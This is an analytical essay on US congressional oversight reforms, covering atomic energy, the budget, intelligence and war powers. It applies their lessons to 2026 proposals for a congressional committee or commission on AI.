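Congress paid about $2 billion for the first atomic bombs, and nearly all its members learned what the money was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, and no party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats.

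The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed", so the committee did not have to know what to ask for. All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which could report them to both chambers. The committee had its own staff, and by the 1960s the Commission needed a bill from the committee each year to authorize its spending.

A dispute over a reactor near Detroit shows how these powers worked together. In June 1956, the Commission's safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The Commission approved construction in August anyway. It offered the committee the advisers' letter only in confidence, and the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, refused. In 1957 the committee wrote a law that gave the advisers a permanent legal status and required public reports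 and public hearings on new reactors. The law did not stop the Detroit reactor, which had a partial meltdown in 1966 that hurt nobody. But the committee had found a weakness in how the Commission made decisions and corrected it in about a year.

The same law also protected the industry by capping compensation for a reactor accident at $560 million, although a government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Companies had said they would not build reactors without a limit.

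Over time the committee became more of a promoter than an overseer. Many members came from states with nuclear laboratories or weapons plants, and they saw the technology's success as partly their own. Because no other committee handled atomic energy bills, critics had nowhere else in Congress to go. When engineers and environmental groups questioned in the early 1970s whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, the committee's leaders mostly defended the program. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, largely because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee too and divided its work among several committees.

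The committee was captured through shared enthusiasm more than through bribery. Its members and staff probably understood reactors better than anyone else in Congress, but their expertise did not make them skeptical of the technology.

### The 1974 Budget Act

The 1946 act had also required the two chambers to agree on a ceiling for federal spending each year. They could not agree in 1947, agreed in 1948 but then exceeded the ceiling, and stopped trying after 1949. The joint committee in charge had about a hundred members and little staff.

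President Nixon made the problem urgent by refusing to spend money that Congress had approved, a practice known as impoundment. After Congress passed a clean water program over his veto, for example, his administration released only $5 billion of the first $11 billion. Members also depended on the president's budget office for most of their budget figures. Congress passed the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act by votes of 401–6 in the House and 75–0 in the Senate, and Nixon signed it in July 1974, four weeks before he resigned.

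The act created a budget committee in each chamber and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The leaders of the two chambers appoint the CBO's director, who can obtain data from agencies. The act also limited impoundment. If a president wants to cancel spending, the administration must release the money unless Congress approves the cancellation within 45 days in session.

CBO has contradicted presidents of both parties, including when their own party controlled Congress. In February 1994, when Democrats held both the White House and Congress, it estimated that President Clinton's health care plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, while the administration had said the plan would reduce them by about $60 billion. The plan failed that year for many reasons, but its opponents repeatedly quoted the estimate. Democratic members probably wouldn't have requested such an embarrassing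 analysis, but CBO produced it because an earlier Congress had made cost estimates routine.

That routine also protects CBO. Every committee needs an estimate for its bills, so members of both parties depend on the office even when they dislike the results. The Office of Technology Assessment never had as many regular users. In 2017, some House Republicans tried to abolish the CBO division that produces the estimates, but the House rejected the proposal 309–116.

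The limits on impoundment have held up less well. *Chadha* ended a provision that let one chamber overrule a president who delayed spending. A president can also avoid the 45-day limit by sending a request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days end. President Trump did this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let him keep most of it frozen while the case continued. CBO can still tell members exactly what such a move costs, but members decide whether to object.

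The act also failed to make Congress meet its budget deadlines. Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time only four times since the new timetable took effect.

### The intelligence committees

Before the 1970s, a few senior members of Congress oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and most preferred not to ask much. Senator Leverett Saltonstall admitted in 1956 that members were reluctant to learn the agency's secrets, even though the agency was willing to share them. In December 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans in the United States. The Senate set up an investigation under Frank Church, which uncovered assassination plots abroad and the FBI's long campaign against civil rights and antiwar groups.

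The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Both have staff with security clearances and write a yearly bill that authorizes intelligence spending. A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", the phrase from the Atomic Energy Act. The Senate committee has eight members from the majority and seven from the minority, regardless of the party balance in the chamber. A minority vice chairman presides when the chairman is absent. The House committee gave the majority a larger advantage.

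#### What access to secrets achieved

The Senate committee's study of CIA interrogation after September 11 is the clearest case of congressional staff checking an agency's technical claims for themselves. Starting in 2009, a small team reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The agency had defended harsh interrogation by citing plots it said the interrogations had stopped. The staff examined 20 of the most prominent examples and found each wrong in some fundamental respect. Republicans on the committee withdrew from the study early. They and the CIA disputed its conclusions, though the agency conceded some errors. After the committee published a summary in December 2014, the Senate voted 78–21 to restrict interrogators to methods in a published Army manual, and the limit became law.

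The study also came very late. The CIA began using these methods in 2002, but the full Senate committee did not receive a briefing until 2006, and President Obama had ended the program before the study began. The committee corrected the record and made the program harder to repeat, but did not stop it.

#### Where oversight of secrets failed

The duty to inform Congress has exceptions, and presidents have stretched them. In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell the committees. The committees learned of the sales ten months later from press reports about a Lebanese magazine's story. After September 11, the Bush administration described its warrantless surveillance program to only a handful of congressional leaders, who could not discuss it with staff. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller,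 the Senate committee's vice chairman, complained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program alone.

A briefing on a technical subject is therefore close to useless without staff. Even a member who understands the briefing may be unable to act on it. In 2013, the director of national intelligence told a public hearing that the government did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden knew this was false but could not say so because the program was classified. Senate rules let the Senate publish secrets over a president's objection, but it has apparently never done so.

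The two committees also behaved differently when they investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The House committee split into hostile camps that published rival memos and reports, while the Senate committee produced five volumes with broad support from both parties. The Senate committee's nearly even party split may have helped, but the comparison can't show that it did, because senators in general faced less partisan pressure than House members and the committees had different chairmen.

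### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over Nixon's veto, after years of war in Vietnam and secret bombing in Cambodia. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves, the forces must leave after 60 days, or 90 if they need more time to withdraw safely. On paper, this is one of the strongest checks Congress has written, because the deployment must end even if Congress does nothing.

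Presidents avoid starting the clock by sending reports "consistent with" the resolution that do not cite the clause that triggers it. Only one of more than 130 reports has cited that clause. President Ford sent it in 1975, after the fighting to rescue a merchant ship's crew had ended. In 2011, American forces helped bomb Libya for well over 60 days. The Obama administration argued that their limited role did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The resolution originally let Congress order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but *Chadha* cast doubt on that power too. President Trump vetoed resolutions to end American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and hostilities against Iran in 2020.

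Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, attributes the growth of presidential power in foreign affairs to three habits that reinforce one another: presidents take the initiative, Congress acquiesces and courts tolerate it. Koh himself defended the administration's reading of "hostilities" to the Senate in 2011, as the State Department's legal adviser. Koh's paper adds that presidents can now use special operations, cyberweapons and AI with almost no congressional oversight. A 60-day clock that starts with troops in combat is poorly suited to any of these.

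The resolution may still have had some effect, since presidents send the reports and may keep some operations short to avoid a fight with Congress. Cutting off money has worked better. A spending law ended American bombing in Cambodia in August 1973, three months before the resolution passed, and another set a March 1994 deadline for most American forces to leave Somalia.

### What the reforms had in common

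| Reform | Guaranteed information | Own staff | Power over bills or money | Bipartisan structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff, 1946 | No new right | Yes | Bills | Staff only, and it faded |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Yes, as events happened | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Budget committees and CBO, 1974 | Yes, agencies' budget data | Yes | Committees only; CBO advises | CBO is nonpartisan; the majority runs the committees |
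| Senate intelligence committee | Yes, with exceptions for covert action | Yes | Both | Yes |
| House intelligence committee | The same | Yes | Both | Weaker |
| War Powers Resolution | A report within 48 hours | None | A vote to end hostilities, now open to veto | None |

Oversight improved where staff worked for people who could write a bill or set a budget. It improved most where Congress also had a right to information that did not depend on an agency's goodwill. The War Powers Resolution set a deadline, but it gave Congress no staff to judge what a president reported and imposed no penalty on a president who read the law narrowly.

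The effect of bipartisan structure is harder to judge. It probably helped the Senate intelligence committee keep working during bitter disputes, but the atomic energy committee was bipartisan too, and both parties agreed on promoting nuclear power. That committee also had every other feature in the table, so these features can make oversight possible without making members want it. In 1956, the committee challenged the Commission over the Detroit reactor. By the early 1970s, under much the same rules, its members' attitudes had changed and it mostly defended the Commission.

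Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most, because four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and this table has only a few of them. Four of the six reforms also date from 1973 to 1977, when Vietnam and Watergate had made members unusually willing to confront presidents. The anger that produced a reform surely also caused some of the improvement that followed, so part of that improvement would have happened without the reform.

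Comparisons within a single case are somewhat better evidence. One law created both CBO and the limits on impoundment, so both began under the same Congress and in the same political mood. Fifty years later, CBO still produces estimates that presidents dislike, while the limits on impoundment have needed members of Congress or judges to defend them, and in 2025 few did. Routine analysis seems to survive changes in political mood better than powers that someone must choose to use. But producing an estimate is also much easier than forcing a president to spend money.

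### Proposals for a committee on AI

Congress has considered a similar committee for technology. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) called for a single committee dedicated to technology and reported that members held at least ten AI hearings across eight committees and subcommittees between March and early July of that year.

In November 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a committee drawn from both chambers. Its article, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, focuses on the automation of AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It calls the threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

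A joint select committee has whatever powers the two chambers give it when they create it. In 2011, Congress gave one such committee very strong powers. Its twelve members, six from each party, had three months to agree on a plan to cut the deficit. They could draw on CBO's analysis, and both chambers would have had to vote on their bill without amendments or a filibuster. They failed to agree on a plan. An even split protects the minority, but it also makes deadlock likely on subjects where the parties disagree, such as preemption of state AI laws.

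Several Democrats want a Senate-only committee. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan one in September, as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal is the most specific. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, the committee would have bipartisan leadership and subpoena power, and would produce legislative recommendations. His proposal covers two columns of the table fairly well. But a committee that can only recommend a bill would have to persuade another committee to take it up, as the House AI task force had to in 2024.

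After the election, Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also hoped it would position Democrats as the party Americans trust. A committee with that purpose might investigate the Trump administration vigorously, but Republicans would have little reason to take part, and it could become inactive under a Democratic president.

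On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin made the proposal that most closely copies the atomic energy committee. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that she wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers and an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models. Slotkin (2026) writes that the committee should have "full power to pass laws". No committee can pass laws alone, so she presumably means the power to send bills to both chambers.

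The comparison with atomic energy fails on access to information. In 1946 the federal government owned the reactors, the bombs and most of the knowledge, so one agency's duty to keep a committee informed covered nearly everything. Today, companies own the AI models. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had to keep a committee fully informed, the committee would learn only what companies had chosen to tell the Center. A new committee could subpoena the companies, but to receive test results and incident reports routinely, it would need a law requiring the companies to provide them.

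Congress can create a committee without the president's signature, so creating one is easier than passing most AI legislation. A resolution creating a Senate committee can still face a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 votes. Hickenlooper writes in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. The new House majority could set up its own committee with no Republican votes.

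### Baird's commission and its precedents

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a temporary body instead. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, would bring together congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would make a first report within six months on four subjects:

1. What the federal government's role should be, and what abilities it needs to build.
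2. What developers and users of AI must do, and how the government should enforce it.
3. How companies, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks.
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

Baird wants Congress to immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies, without waiting for the answers.

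Baird's first precedent is the Aspin–Brown commission, on which she served. Congress created it in 1994 to review the role of intelligence agencies after the Cold War. She credits it with steering the agencies toward threats such as terrorism at a time when some in Congress wanted to abolish the CIA. The commission reported in March 1996, about 17 months after it was created. Congress adopted only modest changes, and the agencies still failed to prevent the attacks of September 11.

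The 9/11 Commission is the more impressive example. It had five members from each party, about 80 staff and subpoena power, and Congress enacted many of its recommendations within five months of its July 2004 report. But it had advantages an AI commission would lack. Nearly 3,000 people had died, and their families pressed Congress and a reluctant President Bush to set up the commission and then to act on its findings.

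Congress also ignored much of the commission's advice about Congress itself. The commission called oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended either a joint committee modeled on the one for atomic energy or one committee in each chamber that controlled both policy and money. Congress was willing to reorganize the executive branch but not to take power from its own chairmen, so it adopted neither.

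A commission would do little for oversight after it reported. The 9/11 Commission closed a month after publishing its findings, and commissions have no power over bills or money. They are better at working out a compromise that members of Congress can support without proposing it themselves. Expert advisers did this for California's governor before SB 53. A federal commission might do the same for the dispute over preemption, while a permanent committee would be suited to checking afterward whether companies and agencies obeyed the law.

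### Jurisdiction, delay and capture

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums, noted that AI does not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. It affects weapons, medicine, schools and banking, and a single committee could not replace the experts on all of these. Hickenlooper suggests a committee that only "complements" the others, but this would add one more to the many already involved. Clinton and colleagues found that agencies overseen by more committees tend to report less congressional influence.

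A narrower subject would help. Congress could give one committee sole charge of how companies develop and test frontier models, and leave AI in hospitals or hiring to the committees that already know those fields. The think tank's interest in automated AI research suggests a similar focus. Existing chairmen would still lose some authority and would probably want something in return, as members did in 1946.

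Delay is a more serious objection to the commission than to a committee. Baird wanted work to start in time for the new Congress to act by spring, but if Congress creates the commission in January 2027, a six-month study would end in July. The 9/11 Commission took 20 months, long enough for AI time horizons to grow about 47-fold at the current rate reported by METR. Creating a commission with legal powers over agencies would also normally require a law, which President Trump could veto. Members who oppose regulation could cite an unfinished study as a reason to wait. Ted Cruz, who objected to Mark Warner's AI safety bill in September, has sponsored a bill with the Democrat Raphael Warnock for a commission on the ethics of new technologies, according to News From The States. That commission's study may be worthwhile, but it would not oblige companies to do anything.

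Capture is a danger for both. Congress has already had one AI commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It had expertise and considerable influence on defense legislation, but many of its members worked for companies that stood to gain from government spending on AI. Baird is right that developers know things a commission needs to hear, but they could testify as witnesses without having a vote on the recommendations.

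Committees need a different protection because their members are politicians who may come to see the industry's success as their own. Regular turnover would help, but committees would lose expertise. The Senate once limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years, but dropped the limit after the 9/11 Commission advised letting members build up expertise. Giving the minority party its own power to call witnesses and issue subpoenas would sacrifice less of that expertise. When House Democrats wanted AI executives to testify under oath about recent security breaches in 2026, they could only send Speaker Mike Johnson a letter asking for it, The Next Web reported.

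Outsiders could also watch for early signs of capture in a committee's choice of witnesses. Lewallen and colleagues call a hearing "positional" if it presents only one side of a debate and "exploratory" if it presents more than one or offers neutral analysis. By their count, 71 percent of science and technology hearings between 1971 and 2010 were exploratory. A single dissenting witness is enough to make a hearing exploratory, so it would be a clear warning sign if an AI committee regularly held positional ones.
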